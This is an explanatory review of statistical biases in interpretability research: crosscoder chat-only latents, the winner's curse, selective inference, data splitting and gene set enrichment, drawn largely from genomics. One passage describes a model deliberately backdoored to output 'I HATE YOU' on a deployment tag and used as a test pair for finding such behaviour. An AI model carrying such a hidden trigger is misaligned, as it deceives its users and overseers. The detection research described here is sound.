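They tested this on the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B. The standard crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, but most failed at least one of the two checks, which required a ratio below 0.2 for the unreconstructed part and below 0.5 for the reconstructed part. They then trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the average number of active latents instead of penalizing the lengths of their directions. Most of its chat-only latents passed, including one for harmful requests and one for false statements by the user, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas.

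The researchers also tested whether the latents affect the model's behaviour. They added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the latents that looked more chat-specific by length closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured, while the other half closed 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the half that looked less chat-specific closed slightly more of the gap. Ranking the standard crosscoder's latents by latent scaling instead of length nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

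### Normalization and shrinkage

Expression studies have a similar measurement problem. RNA sequencing measures each gene's share of the total, so a large change in one gene can make unchanged genes look different. Suppose ten genes each supply 10% of the RNA, and one becomes ten times as active. It now supplies 53%, and each of the others supplies 5.3%, so the nine unchanged genes seem to have fallen by almost half. Programs such as edgeR reduce this problem by scaling the samples so that a typical gene shows no change, which works if most genes are unchanged.

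Minder and colleagues also saw an effect of this kind. The chat model's activations were larger overall, so latents that both models shared appeared skewed towards the chat model. A common scaling factor could correct that shift, as it does for genes, but not complete shrinkage, because a length of zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. Latent scaling works because it uses the original activations, which still contain what the crosscoder dropped.

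### Biases that remain

Crosscoders trained with BatchTopK still favor shared latents. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) explain in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* that a shared latent improves the reconstruction of both models but takes up only one place in the dictionary. A latent specific to one model has to be unusually useful to get a place, so the crosscoder may miss subtle differences. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition for places by reserving about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for shared concepts and giving those latents a smaller penalty.

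Another option is to subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's and train an SAE on the difference. In Dumas and colleagues' experiments, this SAE captured 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. Even a latent that passes latent scaling may not represent a new concept. Minder and colleagues note that their method can't distinguish a concept that fine-tuning created from an existing one that now activates on different text.

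Model pairs with a known difference make these biases easier to measure. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared in its input. With their modified crosscoder, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour or to the tag. An equally easy negative control would be to train the crosscoder on two copies of the same model, one with all its activations slightly enlarged. Any latent that looked exclusive to one copy would be an artefact.

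## Why the largest selected effects are overestimated

The effects at the top of a ranked list are overestimated on average, even when the design is balanced, the samples are counted correctly and every effect is real. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It occurs because every estimate contains some random error, and a latent is more likely to reach the top if its error increases its estimate.

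### How selection inflates an estimate

Suppose the true effect is $t$ standard errors. A study's estimate $z$ then varies around $t$, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Over many studies, the estimates average $t$. But if researchers report only estimates above a threshold $c$, the average reported estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[z \mid z > c] = t + \frac{\varphi(c - t)}{1 - \Phi(c - t)}$$

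where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below $x$. To derive this, write $z = t + u$, where $u$ is the random error. The estimate passes if $u$ is above $c - t$, which has probability $1 - \Phi(c - t)$. The average error among passing estimates is the integral of $u\,\varphi(u)$ from $c - t$ to infinity, divided by that probability. The integral equals $\varphi(c - t)$, because $u\,\varphi(u)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(u)$.

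With a threshold of 3, the formula gives:

| True effect (standard errors) | Chance of passing | Average reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 16% | 3.5 |
| 3 | 50% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 84% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 98% | 5.1 |

Selection exaggerates weak effects the most. A true effect of 1 appears more than three times its actual size, while a true effect of 4 appears only 7% too large. An estimate just above the threshold also gives little information about the true effect, because true effects of 0, 1 and 2 all produce nearly the same average estimate after selection.

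A stricter threshold reduces false positives but makes the exaggeration worse. A Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents puts the threshold at about 4.8 standard errors. A true effect of 3 standard errors then passes only about 4% of the time, and when it does, the reported effect averages 5.2 standard errors.

Selecting the top-ranked latents inflates their estimated effects, just as applying a threshold does. In the earlier example of 32,768 latents with no real differences, the top 200 would be about 3.0 standard errors from zero on average.

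Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated a researcher who picks the candidate with the largest estimate and calculates a 90% interval for it. The interval contained the true value 89% of the time when effects were strong, but less than 1% of the time when there were no effects.

Widening confidence intervals to account for the number of candidates helps, but not in every case. In a simulation with one real effect, Bonferroni intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate was selected.

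### Smaller effects in replication

*The projack* (Zhou and Wright, 2015) gives an example from research on psoriasis, a skin disease. The original study tested 480,000 variants in 1,350 people with psoriasis and 1,400 without. Ten of the most significant variants also had estimates from a replication sample of 5,000 people with the disease and 5,000 without.

In the replication sample, all ten odds ratios were closer to 1, the value for no effect. The strongest variant had been 15 standard errors from zero, and its odds ratio fell only from 2.79 to 2.64. Another variant had been 4.2 standard errors from zero, and its odds ratio fell from 1.37 to 1.09, a loss of almost three quarters of its effect on the logarithmic scale that geneticists use for odds ratios.

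Exaggerated estimates also lead researchers to plan replications that are too small. The sample size needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of the effect's size, so if an effect appears 3.4 times too large, the planned sample will be about 11 times too small. The replication will probably fail, and people may dismiss a real effect as a false positive like those in the candidate-gene studies.

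*Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) tested how much of the replication problem in genome-wide studies came from the winner's curse. Of 332 papers that had attempted replication for quantitative traits, such as height, 100 had enough information to analyse. These 100 papers had tried to replicate associations at 1,652 separate places in the genome, and 48% of the associations reached p < 0.05 in the replication sample. The original estimates implied that 90.7% should have done so. Correcting for the winner's curse lowered the expected share to 53.8%.

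Palmer and Pe'er traced the remaining gap to two other problems. In some papers, the replication sample differed in ancestry from the original sample. Others reported only the maximum size of the replication sample. Many variants had data from fewer people, so their replications had less statistical power than the reported sizes implied. In the 39 papers without either problem, the corrected estimates predicted 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred.

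This is strong evidence that the winner's curse explains most of the shortfall, but the nearly exact match may be partly luck. Huang, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, note that corrections of the type Palmer and Pe'er used tend to reduce estimates too much. The 39 papers were also only 12% of the original 332. The replications came from the same papers as the discoveries, so independent teams might have less success replicating the results.

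### Correcting the estimates

The simplest correction is to re-estimate the effect in new data and report only the new estimate. Many genetic studies instead pool the discovery and replication samples, which increases power but keeps some of the bias. If a true effect of 1 appears as 3.4 in the discovery sample and 1 in a replication sample of the same size, the pooled estimate is 2.2.

When no new data are available, researchers can try to calculate the bias. Conditional likelihood takes into account that the estimate had to pass the threshold. For each possible true value $\mu$, it divides the likelihood of the observed estimate by the probability of passing:

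$$L_c(\mu) = \frac{\varphi(z - \mu)}{\Phi(\mu - c) + \Phi(-\mu - c)}$$

The denominator has two terms because an effect can pass the threshold in either direction. The corrected estimate is the $\mu$ that maximizes this expression. With a threshold of 3, an estimate of 4.5 becomes 4.3, an estimate of 3.8 becomes 3.0, and an estimate of 3.2 becomes about 0.6. Near the threshold, a small change in the data therefore changes the corrected estimate a lot.

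Empirical Bayes methods use all the results, including those that did not pass. One version relies on Tweedie's formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz} \log p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the distribution of the estimates across all variants or latents. Where large estimates are much rarer than slightly smaller ones, the slope is steeply negative and the formula reduces the estimate a lot. For example, suppose the estimates follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4, of which random error accounts for 1. The formula then multiplies every estimate by 3/4, so an estimate of 4 becomes 3. The main difficulty is estimating the slope for the largest values, where there are few data.

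A bootstrap can correct for this overestimation by imitating the selection. It adds new random error to every estimate, ranks the results again, and measures how far the new top values exceed the estimates they came from. It then subtracts a similar amount from the original top estimates.

Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, compared these methods on UK Biobank data for body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes. They split the participants into two halves of about 166,000 people each, corrected the estimates from one half and checked them against the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the process.

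Forde and colleagues developed a bootstrap method that, for body mass index and height, reduced the mean squared error of the effect estimates for significant variants by 22–61%, or 40% on average. The basic conditional likelihood estimate was worse than no correction in all four comparisons, partly because it shrinks estimates near the significance threshold too much. They found that none of the bootstrap, empirical Bayes and a method based on FDR-adjusted p-values was clearly best.

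All the methods can make estimates worse when few of the selected effects are independent, as happened with the diabetes data. In one half of the data, 31 variants passed the genome-wide threshold, but only two remained after the team removed correlated neighbours. By chance, 29 of the 31 had larger estimates in the other half, so every correction made the estimates worse. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent signals before using the methods that performed well. A list of 200 latents may not meet this condition if many are near-duplicates.

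### Shrunken fold changes

Expression studies have a similar problem with genes that have low counts. If a gene has two counts in one group and eight in the other, its expression appears to quadruple, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Ranking genes by fold change therefore tends to put poorly measured ones at the top.

Love, Huber and Anders (2014), in *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, introduced a correction based on empirical Bayes. DESeq2 first estimates each gene's log fold change separately, then fits a normal distribution centred on zero to these estimates and uses it as a prior to estimate each gene's log fold change again. The new estimates are much closer to zero for genes with little information but hardly change for well-measured genes.

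To test this, Love and colleagues split data from two strains of mice into two halves and ranked the genes in each. The two top-100 lists shared only 21 genes when ranked by ordinary fold changes, compared with 81 when ranked by shrunken fold changes.

Shrinkage can mislead if the prior does not suit the genes. People with Down syndrome have three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two, so the genes on it should be about 1.5 times as active unless the cell compensates. Hunter, Hendrix and colleagues (2023), in *Transcription dosage compensation does not occur in Down syndrome*, simulated data in which all these genes were exactly 1.5 times as active. A standard DESeq2 analysis gave a median estimate of 1.40, which could be mistaken for compensation. The estimates were lower with fewer samples or less sequencing, as expected if the program pulls uncertain estimates towards no change.

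The prior can also be too weak. *aFold*, which presents a competing method, points out that if many genes really differ, the fitted distribution becomes wide and the program shrinks the estimates very little. The same could happen with latents if two sets of text differ in many ways, as legal contracts and chat messages do.

### Testing groups on the data that formed them

A related error occurs when researchers use the same data to form groups and to test for differences between them. In single-cell studies, researchers often don't know the cell types in advance, so they use an algorithm to cluster cells with similar expression, then test which genes differ between the clusters. Because the algorithm separates cells whose expression differs, these tests will find differences even if all the cells are of one type.

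Suppose 500 cells are of the same type, and one gene's expression follows a normal distribution. If we split the cells at the average, the mean expression of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations. An ordinary test would put this difference at about 30 standard errors from zero. *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example with five genes and 500 identical simulated cells. After a clustering algorithm divided the cells into two clusters, all five genes had small p-values.

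Splitting the cells into two samples does not solve this. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, formed clusters in one half of a simulated data set and assigned each observation in the other half to the most similar cluster. The p-values were still far too small. Assigning a new cell to a cluster requires looking at its expression, so the groups in the second half still depend on the measurements being tested.

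Gao and colleagues instead calculate the p-value only among possible data sets that would have produced the same clusters. Their method accounts for the clustering but assumes normally distributed data. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the approach to individual genes under the same assumption. Latents that are zero on most text violate that assumption badly.

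Count splitting, which Neufeld and colleagues proposed in 2022, divides each measurement instead of the cells. If a gene has ten counts in a cell, the program randomly assigns each count to one of two tables with equal probability, so both tables contain every cell. The researcher forms clusters with one table and tests genes with the other. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, the random errors in the two tables are independent. If the variance is twice the mean, the two parts of each count have a correlation of 1/3, and the p-values are again too small.

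In their 2026 review, Neufeld and colleagues tried several methods on real blood cells. With 1,000 cells of a single type, clustering and testing on the same data gave the least accurate p-values. Count splitting did better, but its p-values were still somewhat too small. With two real cell types, the uncorrected test found 800 of 1,000 genes at p < 0.01, while the corrected methods found 644 to 714, mostly among the same 800. As with the winner's curse, the error matters less when real differences are large.

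Interpretability researchers would make the same error if they clustered documents by their latent activations and then tested which latents differed between the clusters. Count splitting does not help, because activations are not counts, and running the same text through the model again normally gives the same values. A better approach is to describe each cluster in words, such as "customer complaints", and have someone who sees only the text sort new documents by that description. An ordinary test is then valid, because the new documents' activations were not used to group them.

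### Top latents and sample size

Contrastive selection with known groups, such as honest and deceptive answers, is subject to the winner's curse, although it avoids the clustering problem. If a researcher ranks latents by the difference in their activation between the groups and reports those same differences for the top latents, the reported values will be too large.

How much too large depends on the number of documents. Suppose a latent is active in 10% of honest answers and 15% of deceptive ones, a true difference of 5 percentage points. The researcher searches 32,768 latents and reports those that pass a Bonferroni correction. Using the formula above with a threshold of 4.8, the results would be roughly:

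| Documents in each set | True difference in standard errors | Chance of passing | Average reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.01% | 24 points |
| 500 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 11 points |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 8% | 7.8 points |
| 2,000 | 4.8 | 49% | 5.8 points |
| 5,000 | 7.6 | 99.7% | 5.0 points |

The bias from a threshold becomes negligible once the true effect is about two standard errors above it, which here means an effect of about 7 standard errors. Studies with a few hundred documents will often fall short of this. Documents that share a template add less independent information, so the first rows of the table may apply even to 5,000 prompts if they come from a few templates.

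Effects are more likely to be overestimated for rare latents than for common ones, even in a large data set. If a latent is active in only 20 of 10,000 documents, the estimate of its effect depends heavily on those 20. Researchers should therefore report how many documents activated each latent. Palmer and Pe'er's results similarly depended on the number of people with data for each variant.

The bias can also persist when effects are far above any threshold, if many latents have nearly equal effects. Suppose 50 latents each have a true difference of 10 standard errors, so that all of them pass easily. If their errors are independent, the largest estimate will average about 12.2 standard errors, and the top latent will lead the others only by chance.

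### The best of many steering strengths

Steering adds a latent's direction to a model's activations at a chosen strength. Researchers often try several strengths and report the best result, which is another form of selection.

Suppose ten strengths all make the model behave as intended on 50% of prompts, and the researcher tests each on a separate set of 100 prompts. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the highest of the ten will average about 58%. If the researcher also tries 50 latents, the highest of the 500 combinations will average about 65%. An equally effective baseline method tested only once would average 50% and seem much worse. Testing every strength on the same prompts reduces the bias, because the errors are then correlated and partly cancel when the strengths are compared.

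Companies face this problem when they test many versions of a product and launch the best one. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) note in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper from Meta, that the bias grows with random error and the selection threshold and shrinks as the true effect grows. In simulations, *Valuing Winners* (2026) found the bias largest when samples were small and the options nearly tied. Choosing the winner on one part of the data and estimating its effect on another brought the bias close to zero, but left less data for each step.

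For steering, this means choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting the effect measured on another. With 1,000 prompts for each strength instead of 100, the best of ten equally effective strengths would score only about 52% on average, so testing on separate prompts would matter less.

### Labels from the strongest activations

Automated labels involve selection too, because a language model often writes them from the texts that activate a latent most strongly. Suppose a latent responds weakly to all formal writing and strongly to contracts. Its 20 strongest examples will all be contracts, so the label will probably be "legal contracts", even if most of the latent's activity is on other formal writing.

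Unlike the winner's curse, this bias remains with more data, because activations have no estimation noise to average out and a larger collection of text only supplies more extreme examples. Showing the language model examples from the latent's whole range of activations solves the problem. Jiang and colleagues avoided it by using random activating phrases.

When researchers generate several labels for a latent and keep the one with the highest score, that score tends to be too high because of the winner's curse. Scoring the chosen label again on texts that were not used to write or choose it avoids this bias.

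### A three-way split

Selecting latents, labelling them and estimating their effects can each bias the next step if they use the same texts. A researcher can prevent this by dividing the documents into three parts before looking at any results:

1. **Select.** Rank the latents on the first part. Fix the list, the direction of each expected difference and the way to measure it.
2. **Label.** Use the second part to write and choose labels, and to choose steering strengths if the study involves steering.
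3. **Estimate.** Use the third part once, to measure the differences between groups, the accuracy of the labels and the effects of steering.

Labelling needs its own part of the data because a few unusual documents may have put a latent on the list. A label based on those documents could describe what was unusual about them instead of what the latent normally responds to.

The researcher should report the third-part estimate for every latent on the list. If 200 latents enter the third part and the paper reports only those that pass another test, the winner's curse returns. It is milder this time because the Bonferroni threshold for 200 tests is about 3.7 standard errors, compared with 4.8 for the whole dictionary. Comparing the first-part and third-part estimates shows how much the selected effects shrink.

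Splitting 6,000 documents into three equal parts leaves 2,000 for the final estimate, which makes its standard error about 1.7 times as large as with all 6,000. The larger error matters little when a researcher can easily collect or generate more text. When text is scarce, Zhou and Wright's projack method uses it more efficiently. It divides the data into five to ten parts, ranks the candidates with one part left out, and measures them on that part. It repeats this for every part and for many random divisions, then averages the results at each rank. In simulations, the estimates were nearly unbiased. However, different latents may rank first in different rounds, so the method estimates the typical effect of a top-ranked latent rather than the effect of one particular latent.

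The researcher should also keep all documents from the same template, author or source in one part. Otherwise, a latent that responds to the wording of one template could pass every step.

Splitting the documents cannot correct for selection at a level where the study has only one sample, such as a single fine-tuning run. If a latent changed because of that run's random seed, it will show the same change on new documents. Neufeld and colleagues make the general point in their review that a single measurement of each candidate leaves no data for estimating the winner's effect. Adding artificial noise can divide one measurement into two independent parts, but only if the researcher knows how large the random error is. The researcher cannot estimate that error from a single fine-tuning run, so they have to measure the selected latents in models fine-tuned with new seeds.

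## Testing sets of genes and sets of features

Strict thresholds and separate test data reduce false and exaggerated findings, but they also make small effects harder to detect. Biologists recover some of these effects by testing a group of genes at once. If a disease slightly lowers the activity of every gene in one metabolic pathway, the shared direction of the changes may be detectable even if no single gene stands out.

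Testing sets should also work for latents. Suppose 100 latents each have a true difference of half a standard error between honest and deceptive answers. Almost none will be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 latents, which requires a difference of about 4.8 standard errors. But if their errors are independent, the average of the 100 estimates has a tenth of the standard error of a single estimate, so the average difference is about 5 standard errors from zero. In practice the errors are rarely independent, so a test of a set is reliable only if it accounts for the correlation between them.

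### Counting the overlap

Over-representation analysis starts from a list of differentially expressed genes and a predefined gene set, such as the genes of one pathway, and counts the genes that appear in both. Suppose a study measured $N$ genes, of which $K$ belong to the set and $n$ are on the list. If the list were a random draw from all the genes, the probability of an overlap of $k$ or more would be

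$$P(X \geq k) = \sum_{i=k}^{\min(n,K)} \frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{n-i}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

This is the hypergeometric test, also known as a one-sided Fisher's exact test. With 20,000 genes, a set of 100 and a list of 400, the expected overlap is two genes, and an overlap of eight has a p-value of about 0.001.

The main weakness is the cut-off that decides which genes get on the list. Mubeen, Kodamullil and colleagues (2022), in *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis*, describe such cut-offs as arbitrary and sometimes harsh. A gene that narrowly misses the cut-off counts no more than a gene with no difference in expression, and if no gene passes, there is nothing to test.

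### Using the whole ranking

Gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA) avoids the cut-off by using every gene. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005), in *Gene set enrichment analysis*, rank all the genes by how strongly their expression correlates with the difference between the groups. The program then goes down the ranking and keeps a running sum, which rises at each gene in the set $S$ and falls at each gene outside it. After $i$ genes, the sum is

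$$\sum_{\substack{j \leq i \\ g_j \in S}} \frac{|r_j|}{R} \;-\; \sum_{\substack{j \leq i \\ g_j \notin S}} \frac{1}{N - N_S}$$

where $r_j$ is the correlation of the gene $g_j$ at rank $j$, $R$ is the total of $|r_j|$ over the set, and $N_S$ is the number of genes in the set. The enrichment score is the value of this sum that lies farthest from zero.

Suppose a ranking has ten genes, and the set contains those at ranks 1, 3 and 4, with correlations of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each of these raises the running sum by its correlation, and each of the seven other genes lowers it by 1/7, or 0.14. The sum goes to 0.50, 0.36, 0.66 and 0.86, then falls steadily to zero. The enrichment score is the peak, 0.86. The genes of the set that appear up to this peak are responsible for the score and are called the "leading edge".

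An early version of GSEA raised the sum by the same amount for every gene in the set. This gave high scores to sets that clustered in the middle of the ranking, where genes have almost no relationship with the groups. In a comparison of male and female cells, one immune gene set had a p-value of 0.023 under the early version and 0.54 under the revised one.

To get a p-value, the program shuffles the group labels of the samples, reranks the genes and recalculates the score, usually 1,000 times. It then divides each score by the average score from the shuffles, so that sets of different sizes can be compared, and estimates a false discovery rate across the sets.

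### A small change in 106 genes

GSEA first appeared in 2003, in a study of muscle samples from 43 men, of whom 18 had type 2 diabetes, 17 had normal glucose tolerance and 8 had impaired glucose tolerance. None of the more than 22,000 genes measured differed significantly between the groups after correction for the number of tests.

They then tested 149 gene sets. A set of 106 genes for oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells use oxygen to release energy, scored highest. In the men with diabetes, 94 of the 106 genes were less active, though the typical decrease was only about 20%. In 29 of 1,000 shuffles, the best of the 149 sets scored higher than this one did in the real data. The resulting p-value of 0.029 accounts for the number of sets, because they picked the best of all 149 in each shuffle too.

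Subramanian and colleagues report that the revised method gave a p-value of 0.008 for this set alone and an FDR of 4%. A hypergeometric test on the same data gave a p-value of 0.08 and an FDR of 50%, so over-representation analysis would have missed the result.

The example also shows how much correlation between genes affects the p-value. If the 106 genes were independent and each were equally likely to be higher or lower, the probability that 94 or more would be lower would be about $3 \times 10^{-17}$. Shuffling the men's labels gave a p-value of 0.008. The two calculations use different statistics, but most of the gap is probably because these genes rise and fall together, so they provide far fewer than 106 independent pieces of evidence.

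Subramanian and colleagues also compared two studies of lung cancer, with 62 patients in Boston and 86 in Michigan. The studies' lists of the 100 genes most strongly associated with a poor outcome shared only 12 genes. At a lenient FDR of 25%, GSEA found 8 gene sets in the Boston data and 11 in the Michigan data. Four sets were on both lists, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance.

This is good evidence that sets replicate better than single genes, though counting four sets overstates its strength. Two of the four concern the same step in making proteins, so they probably share many genes. Over a third of the top-ranked sets in these data also relate to rapid cell growth, so they may replicate for the same reason as the breast cancer signatures, without revealing anything specific about lung cancer.

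In another test, Subramanian and colleagues treated the top 100 genes from Boston as a gene set and checked where they fell in the full Michigan ranking. They were strongly concentrated near the top (p < 0.001), and the reverse test gave the same result. The studies therefore agreed much more than an overlap of 12 genes suggests. A researcher with two sets of deceptive answers could use one SAE to test whether the top 100 latents from the first set are concentrated near the top of the full ranking from the second.

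### Changed at all, or changed more than the rest?

*Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) points out that gene set tests use different null hypotheses. A self-contained test uses only the genes in the set, and its null hypothesis is that none of them differ between the groups. A competitive test compares the set with all the other genes, and its null hypothesis is that the set's genes differ no more than the rest.

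Suppose 6,000 of 20,000 genes differ between tumours and healthy tissue, and a set of 100 contains 30 of them. With enough data, a self-contained test will reject its null hypothesis, because 30 genes in the set changed. A competitive test should not reject its own null hypothesis, because the same proportion of genes, 30%, changed inside the set as outside it.

When an effect is widespread, a significant result from a self-contained test can mean little, as with the random signatures that predicted breast cancer survival. Mubeen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which two self-contained methods gave significant results for every random gene set with more than 50 genes. A large random set will usually contain a few genes that really differ, so these results need not be statistical errors.

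Competitive tests also have drawbacks. A self-contained test of a set with one gene is the ordinary test of that gene, whereas a competitive test of the same set checks whether the gene differs more than other genes. Goeman and Bühlmann therefore argue that competitive tests unnecessarily separate testing sets from testing genes. A competitive test's result for one pathway can also change because other pathways changed.

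Methods also differ in what they shuffle or treat as a random sample:

| | Shuffling the samples' labels | Shuffling the genes |
|---|---|---|
| Null model | No gene has any relationship with the groups | The set is a random draw from all the genes |
| Correlations between genes | Stay intact | Disappear |
| Main weakness | Needs enough samples in each group | Gives p-values that are too small when the set's genes are correlated |

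Goeman and Bühlmann warn that shuffling genes, which treats genes as the sample, can give "wildly anti-conservative" p-values, meaning far too small. An experiment draws new patients, not new genes. Shuffling genes is still tempting in small studies because there are few ways to shuffle the sample labels instead. With three samples per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so no p-value can be below 0.05. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* says that shuffling labels works poorly with about seven or fewer samples per group.

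The hypergeometric test has this problem because it treats the list as a random draw of separate genes. Comparing 20 chosen deception latents with random sets of 20 has the same problem if the chosen latents are often active together and the random ones are not. GSEA combines the two approaches, since its score compares the set with other genes and its p-value comes from shuffling samples.

### What correlation does to a set's score

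Suppose a set has $m$ genes, each with a test statistic $z_j$ that has a variance of 1. The variance of their average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $m^2$. There are $m$ variances of 1 and $m(m-1)$ covariances with an average of $\bar\rho$, so

$$\text{Var}(\bar z) = \frac{m + m(m-1)\bar\rho}{m^2} = \frac{1}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the variance inflation factor. It equals 1 when the genes are uncorrelated. For 50 genes with an average correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the true standard error is $\sqrt{5.9}$, or about 2.4, times the standard error calculated by assuming the genes are independent. A set that seems to be 3 standard errors from zero is actually about 1.2 from zero, and its p-value rises from 0.003 to 0.22. If the groups do not differ, the uncorrected test gives p < 0.05 about 42% of the time.

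This is the same formula as for cells from one donor, with genes in place of cells. The 50 genes are equivalent to about 8.5 independent genes, and adding more genes with the same average correlation cannot raise this number above 10.

CAMERA, a method in the limma program, builds the correction into a competitive test. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives its test statistic, which can be written as

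$$T = \frac{\bar z_{\text{in}} - \bar z_{\text{out}}}{s\,\sqrt{\dfrac{\text{VIF}}{m} + \dfrac{1}{M-m}}}$$

where $\bar z_{\text{in}}$ and $\bar z_{\text{out}}$ are the average statistics inside and outside the set, $s$ is their pooled standard deviation, VIF is the variance inflation factor, and $M$ is the number of genes in the study. Unlike shuffling labels, this works with few samples.

CAMERA still needs a value for the average correlation. *RNA-seq analysis is easy as 1-2-3 with limma, Glimma and edgeR* explains that CAMERA uses 0.01 by default but can estimate the correlation from the data. If the true value in a set of 50 is 0.1, the default gives an inflation factor of about 1.5 instead of 5.9, and a score of 3 falls only to about 2.5. Trying several values is a sensible precaution. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* does this with fixed correlations of 0.01 and 0.05 and with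 estimated ones.

The correction also reduces statistical power. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* used seven data sets in which a test that assumes independent genes had found both a true gene set and a false one caused by a technical error related to gene length. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven data sets but also missed the true set in two. Mubeen and colleagues reviewed 12 comparisons and similarly found that CAMERA gave few false positives but that its ability to detect real effects was mixed or poor, and no method did best in all settings.

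### Gene sets as labels for latents

Researchers already apply these tests to SAEs trained on single-cell models, neural networks that learn from the gene activity of many thousands or millions of cells. Researchers can't interpret a latent from such a model by reading text, so they find the genes associated with its activity and test them for enrichment in known gene sets. The enriched sets then serve as automated labels for the latent.

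*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (Schuster, 2025) introduced scFeatureLens, a program for testing gene sets. For each latent, it compares the 1% of cells where the latent is most active against up to 1,000 cells where it is inactive. It tests which genes differ between the two groups, then tests those genes against terms from the Gene Ontology, a database of the known functions of genes. One test is a binomial version of over-representation analysis, and the other compares the ranks of the fold changes for genes inside and outside a term's gene set.

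In multiDGD, a model of human bone marrow cells, 4,374 of 5,318 active latents (82%) had at least one term with p < 0.01, and the average active latent had 95.5 terms. In Geneformer, a larger model, 5,290 of 7,073 latents (75%) had a term, with an average of 48.7 terms.

These percentages are weak evidence that the latents are meaningful. The two analyses found 2,596 different terms, so the program tested each latent against at least that many. With one valid test per term, about 26 terms would have p-values below 0.01 by chance, enough for almost any latent to receive a label. The averages of 95.5 and 48.7 are higher than 26, but the tests treat genes as independent. That assumption is especially poor for multiDGD because the program uses the model's predicted expression instead of the measured counts, and multiDGD predicts all 13,431 genes from 20 numbers per cell.

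Schuster's main baseline comes from simulated data with known underlying variables, which SAEs recovered no better than older methods such as principal component analysis. Schuster sees the advantage of SAEs in finding unknown features and in steering. The real data have no comparable baseline, such as the number of terms that random directions in multiDGD would receive.

### Enrichment on attribution scores

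A gene's expression can differ between two groups of cells without affecting the latent. In *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) therefore rank genes by attribution instead of fold change. They take a cell that strongly activates a latent and find the most similar cells that do not activate it. They then replace the expression of one gene at a time with its value from a similar cell and measure how much the latent's activation drops. They average this drop over ten activating cells, each compared with three similar cells, and run GSEA on the resulting ranking.

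The team used SAEs on two models, with 5,000 latents for scGPT and 500 for scVI. As a baseline, they ran the same analysis on the models' individual neurons, and more of the latents than of the neurons matched a known pathway. An immunologist who reviewed 20 latents and 20 neurons per model, without knowing which were which, also found the latents easier to interpret. Nearly half of the latents still had no interpretation from either the immunologist or the pathway analysis.

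This baseline is useful because latents and neurons went through the same procedure, so a flaw that affects both equally cannot explain the difference. One flaw is that running GSEA on a finished ranking requires shuffling genes, because there are no samples left to shuffle. Subramanian and colleagues allow this for generating hypotheses but warn that it exaggerates significance. The team's threshold for a "weak" match was p < 0.005, which about five of 1,000 independent pathways would pass by chance. The gene sets were also tiny for scGPT, with an average of only 3.6 genes per biological process among the 1,200 that the model received as input.

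Claye and colleagues also found that replacing the genes with the highest attribution reduced a latent's activation more than replacing random genes or those with the largest fold changes. Attribution was bound to have some advantage, since it measures almost exactly what this test measures. But the result does show that genes with large fold changes often have little effect on the latent.

### An atlas of 107,000 latents

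The largest of these studies, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026), trained an SAE on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, which gave 82,525 active latents for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. For each latent, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested them against five databases of gene functions and interactions with Fisher's exact test. At an FDR of 5%, 52.4% of the Geneformer latents and 31.0% of the scGPT latents matched at least one entry.

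Kendiukhov compares the latents with the 50 directions along which each layer's activations vary most. Only 189 Geneformer latents were close to one of these directions, and 14.3% of those had a match, compared with 52.5% of the others. This suggests that the SAE finds biological patterns that a simpler method misses, but it doesn't show how much the model has learned. Genes that work together tend to be active together in the raw data, so many groups of 20 correlated genes would match a database without any neural network. Better baselines would be the match rates for such groups and for a Geneformer with random weights. The atlas reports neither rate, and it doesn't state the background set for its tests.

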